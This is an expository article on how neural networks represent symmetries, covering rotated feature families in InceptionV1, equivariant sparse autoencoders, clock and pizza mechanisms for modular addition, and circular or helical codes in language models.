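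Networks with the same function can have different RSMs even when the data have no symmetry. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study weight changes that leave the output of a network with one hidden layer the same for every possible input. For instance, adding a hidden unit with zero output weights doesn't affect the output, but the unit dominates the RSM if its input weights are large enough. Using such changes, they constructed networks with exactly the same function and nearly uncorrelated RSMs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly proves that linear CKA between networks with the same function can approach zero.

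These changes can also make networks with different functions look alike. Theiss and colleagues prove that the RSM of a sufficiently wide ReLU network can be made to have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 with the RSM of any other such network on the same inputs, without changing the first network's function. A high similarity score between a toy network and a large one therefore doesn't prove that they compute the same thing.

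Theiss and colleagues find that the range of possible scores grows with width up to a limit, whereas the effect of the offset shrinks as more neurons cover the circle. The two results are compatible because Theiss and colleagues consider every set of weights that gives the same function, including sets that training may never reach. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights leaves only one possible RSM. The four-neuron code does not meet those conditions. Changing its offset rotates all the weight vectors without changing their lengths, so a preference for small weights does not favor any offset.

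## Features that appear as rotated copies of one another

The neurons in the four-neuron code all had the same response curve, shifted to different preferred angles. A trained image classifier may store rotation in much the same way, with a layer containing a family of detectors that respond to the same pattern at different orientations. Rotating the image would then shift the response from one detector to the next. The rule ρ(g) for such a layer is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the activations.

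### Curve and line detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined its neurons by hand and found many that looked like transformed copies of one another. One family has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. The companion article *Curve Detectors* points out that training on ImageNet rewarded only correct image categories and did not explicitly encourage such neurons to form. To check whether the curve detectors were rotated copies of one another, the researchers took images that strongly activated one detector, rotated them and recorded how the others responded.

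Line detectors repeat after half a turn, because a line then looks the same, and some detectors of hatched textures repeat after a quarter turn. Rotated families are common in the early layers. In the middle layers they become less prominent, and left-right mirrored pairs become more common. This fits the training photographs, in which a dog may face either way but is rarely upside down.

The weights between families follow a pattern too. Let W(a→b) be the weight from neuron a to neuron b in the next layer, and let ga be the family member that detects a's pattern after a turn g. An architecture with built-in equivariance enforces

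W(a→b) = W(ga→gb),

and Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 had come close to this by itself. In one example, four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, connect to four later ones. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The table of connections depends only on the difference in orientation, so it is circulant, like Perin and Deny's Gram matrices. Each connection is also a small filter over positions in the image, and this filter turns along with the curves. When the image makes a quarter turn, the early activations move one place along the family, and the weights make the later ones do the same.

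A later neuron can also combine a whole family of rotated features into one that doesn't depend on orientation. InceptionV1 builds circle detectors from curve detectors this way.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have gaps, that members can be wired slightly differently, and that they picked the curve detectors in this example for their clean weights and even spacing. To check that they were not seeing patterns that weren't there, they trained another network in which half the neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors, but its accuracy was very poor and the researchers matched the families by eye. *Curve Circuits* (2021) provides a firmer check. The researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the principles they had read from InceptionV1. Its curve neurons responded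 much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely if the researchers had misread the weights.

### Why symmetric networks can need symmetric layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that under certain conditions, a network can be equivariant as a whole only if every layer is equivariant. The argument is short for an invariant network with one hidden layer,

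f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where σ is the activation function. Since f(gx) = f(x), replacing W₁ with W₁g doesn't change the function. Now suppose that the only way to change the weights without changing the function is to reorder the hidden neurons. Then there must be a permutation matrix P with

W₁g = PW₁ and W₂P = W₂.

The first equation means that rotating all the filters in the layer only reorders them, so the layer contains the rotated copies of each filter. The second means that these copies have equal output weights. Shahverdi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all layers of deeper networks at once and show that the permutations combine as the rotations do.

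The theorem's main assumption, the one about the weights, is called identifiability. Mathematicians have proved it for tanh networks, excluding degenerate weights and allowing a neuron's sign to flip. It remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. Inactive neurons violate it. For example, suppose a network computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂) and has a second hidden neuron, σ(2x₁ + 3x₂), with an output weight of zero. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the second neuron but not the output. The theorem allows for this by first setting the unused neuron's input weights to zero.

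The theorem also requires exact equivariance on every possible input. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) describes how a network can do without families when its symmetry holds only on the data. If an important feature appears in several orientations in every image, a single detector for one orientation is enough. Finally, the proof covers layers that run one after another, without the residual connections that most transformers have. For networks with softmax attention, identifiability is unproven even without those connections.

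Equivariant layers don't have to contain families of distinct rotated copies. Under C_4, a filter has four distinct orientations, two if only a half turn leaves it unchanged, or one if a quarter turn does. The theorem doesn't determine which kind of filter a network will learn.

If a tanh network of this kind were exactly invariant to all rotations in SO(2), every filter in its first layer would have to be circularly symmetric. This is because an extremely small rotation g barely changes W₁g, whereas exchanging two different filters changes W₁ abruptly. A finite family of distinct copies, like the four-neuron code, can be at best approximately equivariant between the angles at which its members swap places.

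### Networks trained on mirrored photographs

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with left–right mirroring, a symmetry group with two members. They trained four-layer perceptrons, some as autoencoders and others as classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and included mirrored images in the training data. In the second half of training, they added a penalty that encouraged each network as a whole to be equivariant, but placed no constraint on individual layers.

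The first activation function was either tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters either were symmetric themselves or had a mirrored twin, sometimes with the sign reversed. These are exactly the arrangements the theorem allows, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In the GELU networks, especially the autoencoder, many filters instead had a sign-reversed copy that was not mirrored.

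The difference comes from the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which holds for both ReLU and GELU. It lets a pair of neurons with opposite weights pass a weighted sum of their inputs through the activation function unchanged, as in the four-neuron code. This is useful to an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input. The next matrix can combine each pair to recover the image information linearly, so the layer needs no permutation of its neurons.

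To measure this, Shahverdi and colleagues fitted a matrix to the effect of mirroring on a layer, much as Lenc and Vedaldi did for rotation. They fitted it on 100,000 samples of random noise and tested it on another 100,000. The table gives the median error relative to the size of the activations. Up–down mirroring is included as a comparison because the penalty did not cover it.

| Where measured | Mirroring | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
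|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first activation function | Left–right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| After the first activation function | Up–down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| After the second matrix | Left–right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| After the second matrix | Up–down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The GELU autoencoder's error falls from 0.40 to 0.11 after the second matrix combines the pairs. Anyone who tested only the first layer would have greatly underestimated how regularly the network treats mirrored images. The evidence that neurons swap places is the visual match between filters. The low errors for tanh do not show this by themselves, because the fitted matrix could take any form. Shahverdi and colleagues used a very strong penalty on large weights to make the filters more distinct, and the networks performed only modestly.

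A similar effect appeared in an autoencoder that began with an eight-head attention layer. Mirroring the image approximately mirrored most heads' attention patterns, but two of the heads also exchanged roles.

ReLU networks can develop mirrored families too, even though the theorem doesn't cover them. Bökman and Kahl found many mirror-image pairs among the first-layer filters of VGG11, a convolutional network, after training it on CIFAR-10. The pairs matched more closely with an explicit invariance penalty than with augmentation alone.

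The theorem can't explain the curve detectors in InceptionV1. That network uses ReLU and was trained mostly on upright photographs, so nothing made its output exactly invariant to rotation. A simpler explanation is that photographs contain curves at every orientation and the network needs to detect all of them.

### Sparse autoencoders and a problem with known answers

Looking for families among single neurons can miss features that are spread over several neurons. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, with directions that overlap. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It takes a layer's activations a, computes a longer list of nonnegative numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds a as a weighted sum of learned directions,

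a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

The directions d form the dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising large values of z or allowing only a fixed number of z's entries to be non-zero. Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features.

An ordinary SAE has no way of knowing that two directions belong to the same feature at different orientations. It has to learn each one separately, and several dictionaries may fit equally well. Suppose a feature and its quarter turns produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), one at a time. A dictionary with these four directions rebuilds each activation perfectly. So does a dictionary with the four diagonal directions, because

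(1, 0) = 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71),

apart from rounding. If the SAE may use two directions at once, the reconstruction error can't distinguish the dictionaries. Yet each diagonal direction is active in two of the four poses and matches no true feature.

An equivariant SAE uses the same features to represent an image and its rotated copies, and a learned matrix accounts for how rotation changes the activations. In the example, it needs only one direction and a matrix for the quarter turn, and it can reach zero error only if that direction is the feature in one of its four poses.

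The researchers who introduced this method in November 2025 tested it on artificial activations built from known features and their rotated copies. They measured reconstruction error, recovery and detection. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between the true features and the dictionary directions after the best one-to-one matching. Detection measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a probe predicts whether a true feature is present from the single most relevant entry of z. In one series of tests, each feature had four copies, and the researchers chose at random which pose counted as standard. The table gives the range of average results for three versions of the equivariant SAE, each trained five times.

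| Number of features | Reconstruction error | Recovery | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.095–0.097 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.61–0.68 |
| 18 | 0.094–0.096 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.50–0.68 |
| 32 | 0.093–0.098 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.29–0.45 |

More features mean more overlapping directions that can interfere with one another. Detection falls by almost half between 8 and 32 features, but the reconstruction error hardly changes, so someone who saw only the error would not notice that individual entries had become much less reliable.

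The comparison with ordinary SAEs supports the same conclusion. The tests used 8, 16 and 32 copies of each feature, and adding copies also adds directions that can interfere. The equivariant SAEs had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary ones but recovered and detected the true features better. They also had far fewer parameters than the larger ordinary dictionaries. Their higher error is understandable because one matrix has to account for how all the features rotate. An ordinary dictionary can adapt to each pose separately, which lowers the error whether or not the resulting directions are real features.

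The researchers also tried the method on activations from real image networks, where the true features are unknown. They first checked whether a learned matrix could predict the activations for rotated or mirrored images. Across five networks, it explained between 88% and almost 100% of the variance. For some networks, this was much better than assuming that the activations stay the same. That assumption explained about 18% of the variance for a convolutional autoencoder, but 95% for a pretrained vision transformer, which left little for the matrix to improve.

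Probes classified photographs of galaxies more accurately from equivariant SAE features than from ordinary ones, even though the ordinary SAE reconstructed the activations better. Among the three equivariant versions, the one with the lowest reconstruction error gave the least accurate probes. For two small autoencoders trained on images of simple shapes, however, the equivariant SAEs tended to do better on both reconstruction and probe accuracy.

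### Searching for families automatically

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to find rotated families in InceptionV1 without inspecting neurons by hand. The method adapts the crosscoder, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a single sparse code from which separate decoders rebuild the activations of several layers. Gorton replaced the layers with transformed versions of the same image. The encoder receives only the original image's activations, but the decoder predicts the activations for every version.

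The group consisted of 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and a mirrored version of each. Gorton trained the crosscoder on ImageNet photographs, using a layer called mixed3b, the last of the five early layers that earlier work had studied closely. The method tracked each sampled position in the original image as the image turned.

Each learned feature is therefore a list of 32 blocks, one for each transformation. Rotating a feature means moving its blocks around the list without changing their contents. If feature j is a turned copy of feature i, then some rearrangement of j's blocks should match i. Gorton measured this as

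Sᵢⱼ = max cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ),

where the maximum is over all 32 transformations g. A two-dimensional map based on these similarities showed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the families researchers had already proposed, such as curve detectors. A similar map for an ordinary SAE separated the families less clearly.

That comparison favours the group crosscoder because only its map used a similarity measure that allows for rotation. In the other map, two rotated copies of the same feature could count as unrelated. Gorton describes a fairer way to compare ordinary SAEs, which is to record how each feature responds to all versions of many images and rearrange those responses, but doesn't report results for it. The proposed families are also an uncertain standard, since the researchers who first sorted these neurons regarded many of the groups as categories of convenience.

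Comparing the blocks within one feature shows how that feature responds to rotation. The blocks of a curve feature matched only after a full turn, and those of a line feature after half a turn. This identifies the kind of pattern each feature represents, but it isn't evidence that the network learned a symmetry during training. A half turn leaves a perfect straight line unchanged, so even an untrained network gives the same activations before and after the turn.

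### From the toy dictionary to InceptionV1

The artificial activations and InceptionV1 differ mainly in what the researchers knew before they began.

| | Artificial activations | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| The true features | Chosen by the experimenters | Inferred from responses, weights and dictionaries |
| Which features are copies | Known from the construction | Inferred from similar responses to turned images |
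| The effect of a turn on the activations | Chosen by the experimenters | Unknown, and possibly only roughly regular |
| The standard of success | Agreement with the true features | Agreement with families that researchers had already named |

The toy problem shows that an equivariant dictionary works better when the activations consist of features and their rotated copies, but it gives no evidence that InceptionV1's activations have this structure. Fitting a matrix to a real network's activations can test part of the assumption, but a good fit doesn't identify the features, because the same matrix can describe the true directions and the diagonal ones equally well. Accurate probes show only that a dictionary has kept useful information about the labels, which it could do without matching the network's own features.

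It would be more informative to intervene by shifting the curve family's responses at one position by one place along the family, leaving all other activations unchanged. If later layers use the family as the weights suggest, their curve detectors should respond as if the curve at that position had rotated by one step.

The network that Olah and colleagues trained with built-in rotated copies could also serve as an intermediate test. Its features come from training on photographs, as in InceptionV1, but its architecture determines which neurons are rotated copies of each other. If a group crosscoder couldn't recover those known families, there would be little reason to trust the families it finds in an ordinary network.

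## Modular addition: networks that compute with angles

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers can write down a complete solution to this task on paper and then look for it in a trained network's weights, whereas nobody knows in advance which features an analysis of InceptionV1 should find.

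### Adding as turning

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding 1 rotates every number by 360/p degrees, and p steps lead back to the start. Addition modulo p therefore has the same structure as the rotation group C_p. The experimenter can list all p² sums a + b with their answers, and the symmetry is exact. Adding g to a adds g to the answer, and subtracting g from b at the same time cancels the change.

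The inputs carry less structure than images do. Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that number's place and zeros everywhere else. These vectors are all equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 9. If the network arranges the numbers in a ring, the ring must therefore come from training, whereas a ring of rotated digits may come from the pixels. A matrix rule alone would still prove little, because adding 1 moves the 1 in the list to the next place, which a permutation matrix does exactly.

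The numbers can also go around the circle in different orders. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is the ordinary clock face. With k = 5, a + 1 sits 150 degrees past a, and the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. With k = 2, the numbers 0 and 6 land on the same point. If p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 puts each number at a different point.

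### Scoring answers with a cosine

A network that stores numbers as angles can give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. To compute it from the two separate circles, the network can use two standard identities. If α = w_k a and β = w_k b are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

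For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The score of a candidate c is then 0.87 cos(30°c) + 0.5 sin(30°c), a weighted sum that the output layer can compute.

With one frequency, the runner-up comes close. A second frequency helps because it puts the neighbours of the correct answer elsewhere on the circle.

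| Steps between candidate and correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. For larger p, a single frequency is almost useless in practice. With p = 113, one frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses.

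### A transformer trained modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered correctly on all the training pairs but failed on the test pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Perin and Deny looked for it with rotated digits but did not see it.

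A Fourier transform splits the embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to the 113 numbers, into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give the correct answer a lead of about 2.4 over every other candidate. For each frequency, Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the hidden layer's activations that followed the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance along those directions. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

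These fits don't show that the network depends on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing everything else in the hidden layer slightly improves its performance. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the network uses these directions than a picture of a ring would be. Turning the code would test the rotation more directly than deleting it. Turning each of the five pairs of directions by the angle for one step should raise the network's answer by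 one.

The mechanism formed well before the test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's loss when it could use only the five frequencies, and this loss began to fall while the test loss was still flat. They date the mechanism's formation to between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The accuracy jumped afterwards, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized. Test accuracy at pass 9,000 would therefore not have revealed that the mechanism was nearly finished.

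### The clock and the pizza

The identities above multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply other functions of the inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when the weights don't depend on the inputs. It compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with standard attention and one whose attention always weighted both numbers equally. Both arranged the numbers in circles and answered every question correctly, but their computations appeared to differ. The paper calls the method that uses the product identities the clock and the other method the pizza.

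The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, 10 and 3 have their midpoint at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer, 1. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

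|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for two numbers opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on the others.

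This factor distinguishes the methods. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. A low value means the difference largely determines the logit, as expected for the pizza method. They also compared the gradients of the logits with respect to the two embeddings, which are the same for the pizza method but generally differ for the clock method. Finally, they reduced the embeddings to three circles and measured the accuracy.

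| Measurement | Equal attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variation at a fixed difference | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For single circles isolated in the network with equal attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula could have taken 75% as support for it, so a good fit is much more informative when compared with the fit of a rival formula.

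Circular embeddings are also less common than these examples suggest. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention ranged from equal to standard. Among the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, 34% had circular embeddings. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. The remaining networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues largely did not explain how these networks solved the task.

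### One structure or two

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disputed that the two kinds of attention lead to different methods. They start from neurons whose input, before the ReLU, is a sum of two waves of the same frequency:

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + ψ).

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), had found that this form fits the first hidden layer of both perceptrons and transformers. The offsets φ and ψ then determine the shape of the code. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the sum becomes

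(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) cos φ − (sin w_k a + sin w_k b) sin φ.

The neurons then encode only two independent numbers, regardless of how many neurons there are. These numbers are the coordinates of the two points' vector sum. Over all pairs, the sums fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the neurons encode four independent numbers, which give the angles of a and b separately, so the code forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

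Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to their appendix. Two designs were transformers, one with equal attention and one with standard attention. The other two were perceptrons, one that received the sum of the two embeddings and one that received the embeddings side by side. In both transformers and in the perceptron with summed embeddings, the offsets mostly agreed, which implies a disc. The perceptron with side-by-side embeddings had a torus. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance among the neurons of one frequency, so the clock network, like the pizza network, had a disc.

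They conclude that all the designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, and that a disc is a flattened torus, but their comparisons support a weaker claim. They measured differences between designs with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if two distributions are identical. For the position of each neuron's strongest response, the two transformers differed from each other by 0.03, and from the perceptron with separate embeddings by 0.17 and 0.20. But for the similarity of gradients, the measure that Zhong and colleagues had proposed, the two transformers differed by 0.78. All these differences were statistically significant. The transformers thus have nearly the same shape in the first hidden layer, but their outputs respond differently to changes in the two inputs.

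The disc in the clock network also seems to conflict with an earlier result. Zhong and colleagues found that the accuracy of their clock network did not depend on the difference between the inputs, even when it was restricted to one circle. With a disc, such a network should fail on pairs of inputs at opposite angles, because these pairs all map to the disc's centre. It may succeed because the small remainder outside the disc matters more than its share of the variance suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with standard attention contain an additional wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linearity. Deleting that wave and repeating the one-circle test would show whether the clock network relies on it.

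### Multiplication puts the ring in another order

A researcher can also miss a ring by analyzing the numbers in the wrong order. Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested that networks solved it in a less orderly way than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent disorder to how the analysis ordered the numbers.

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication, and all of them are powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 4, you can add their positions in this list, which are 2 and 4 (counting from 0). The list repeats every six steps, so position 6 is the same as position 0, and the answer is 1. Multiplication modulo 113 likewise becomes addition modulo 112 when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of a single number. When the researchers analysed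 a one-layer transformer using waves over the numbers in this order, a few frequencies were enough to describe its embeddings, and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

For rotated images, the experimenter knows the order from the angles. When no one has identified the group in advance, a failure to find a ring may only mean that the analysis assumed the wrong group.

### Matrices or cosets

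The disagreement is sharper for permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and applying two in succession gives one of the same 120. The result depends on which comes first, so placing the permutations on a circle cannot turn this operation into adding angles.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a generalization of the clock. Each permutation g is represented by a matrix ρ(g), with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is greatest when c = ab. For rotation matrices in the plane, it is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

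Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a perceptron with one hidden layer. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, and the "sign" representation uses a single number, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The embeddings had only 17 independent dimensions, as expected from 16 matrix entries and one sign. When they deleted the part of the logits that the two representations didn't explain, performance was no worse.

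In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few distinct values before the ReLU, and each value corresponded to a coset. For the most common neurons, each coset is the set of all permutations that send a particular object to a particular place.

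In one of their examples, the neuron detects whether the combined permutation sends 5 to 1. The right-hand permutation acts first and sends 5 to some place k, so the left-hand one must send k to 1. The neuron gives the places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of the place that the left-hand permutation sends to 1 and subtracts the value of k. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. A second neuron with reversed signs responds to negative results, so both neurons output zero only if the combined permutation sends 5 to 1. Detectors for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the answer.

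Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is, apart from a constant, a combination of entries of the standard matrices. Finding those matrices in the embeddings therefore doesn't rule out the coset account, and deleting everything else leaves the coset neurons intact. The two accounts can also give the same scores. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. For abc⁻¹, that is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1, and a network with equally strong coset detectors would compute the same count, apart from a constant.

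The accounts differ about the hidden layer. An arbitrary combination of the standard matrix entries can take up to 120 different values, so neurons that take only five are better explained by cosets. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by changing parts of the network, and say that the results confirmed it, but they stress how hard it was to be confident even about a network this small. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a description intended to unify the two accounts. They found that the networks are approximately equivariant in each of their two inputs, and they used the description to prove a lower bound on a given network's accuracy. This is a demanding test of the description, because one that left out an important part of the computation couldn't guarantee high accuracy.

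### Circles and helices in language models

Language models learn about calendars and numbers from text, and some of their internal representations resemble those of the small networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2025), by Engels, Liao and colleagues, describes the best-known case, in which the days of the week and the months of the year are arranged in circles. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, summarizes the work as showing that models answer questions such as which day comes five days after Friday by rotating the circle. Engels and colleagues supported this by intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the evidence isn't limited to plots of the circles.

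A picture of weekdays arranged in a circle would be weak evidence. Seven points can go around a circle in only 360 orders, ignoring direction and starting point, so a search through many features could turn up the right one by chance. This is less likely for the twelve months, which have about 20 million orders, but even a real ring of months may only reflect the training text, in which neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich mention work from 2026 that explains such shapes by how often words occur together. Text may therefore supply a ring, as pixels do for rotated digits, but one-hot numbers do not.

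Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the weekday and month codes from Mistral 7B in three dimensions instead of two and found that the circles bend considerably through the third dimension. They found similar bent loops for colours and calendar dates in text embeddings from OpenAI, and a winding curve for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The order along this curve matched the order of the years almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99). These results are evidence about the shape of the codes. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because it lets later layers read more functions of the year or date with a weighted sum. On a flat circle, a weighted sum can draw on only the cosine and sine of a single frequency, and the small networks obtained more functions by using several circles.

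Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a circle alone can't represent the size of a number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models represent numbers as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. For example, a circle of period 10 records the last digit, and the line records roughly how large the number is. They supported this proposal with interventions in three medium-sized models, and argued that the models add by a version of the clock. The dispute over the small networks bears on the claim about the clock. Replacing a number's activations with a fitted helix can show that a model uses the helix, but the model could be using it in either the clock method or the pizza method.

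### Years, places and stars

With an ordinary probe, the researcher must choose the target in advance, and on a doubled ring the obvious choice, cos θ, fails. The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead learns both the probe and which smooth functions of a quantity are linearly readable. Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books with their release dates and 17,381 places in the United States with their coordinates, and kept half of each set for testing. The activations separated decades and many of the states approximately linearly. For the dates but not the places, he also intervened on the model's activations by adding vectors that trace the recovered curve. He reports that this shifted the release years in the model's completions towards the year he had chosen.

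Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, represent the night sky as a sphere. Their prompts were about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, and included no coordinates. For each object, they trained a linear probe on all the others and used it to predict the object's position in the sky from the eight directions in which the activations varied most. The probe had some success in six of the models, explaining up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A further analysis of distances favoured a sphere over a flat star map.

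If 188 objects were spread evenly over the sky, they would be about 15 degrees apart, so confusing an object with its neighbour would give an error similar to the median of 12 to 21 degrees. The probe may partly do this. When the test object is Betelgeuse, its constellation Orion is still in the training set, and the prompts ask for such neighbours. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test. The signal almost vanished from the eight strongest directions when the prompts were about other topics, such as an object's age or brightness.

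The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly with the probe, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates, so the information must be available in some other form. The other models also have much more precise information about the coordinates than the sphere contains. Berdnikov and Liokumovich made no interventions and leave open what role the sphere plays in the models. Their study is evidence of a spherical shape, but it does not identify a computation that uses it. Rotations in three dimensions act naturally on a sphere, but nothing in the study indicates that the models rotate this one.

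### From the small mechanism to a language model

The weekday circles are the best evidence that the mechanism carries over from the small networks. The weekday questions are modular addition problems, the codes are circular, and interventions link the codes to the answers. The small-network results also gave researchers a reason to look for circles, which they could have missed by searching only for single directions, because a circle needs two.

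The details are less likely to carry over. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order, and concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others. A small network also performs only one task, so Nanda and colleagues could delete everything outside ten directions and improve the network's performance. They caution that larger models combine many more mechanisms and that their own analysis took much manual work. Circular embeddings also became rarer when Zhong and colleagues added layers, and language models have dozens of layers.

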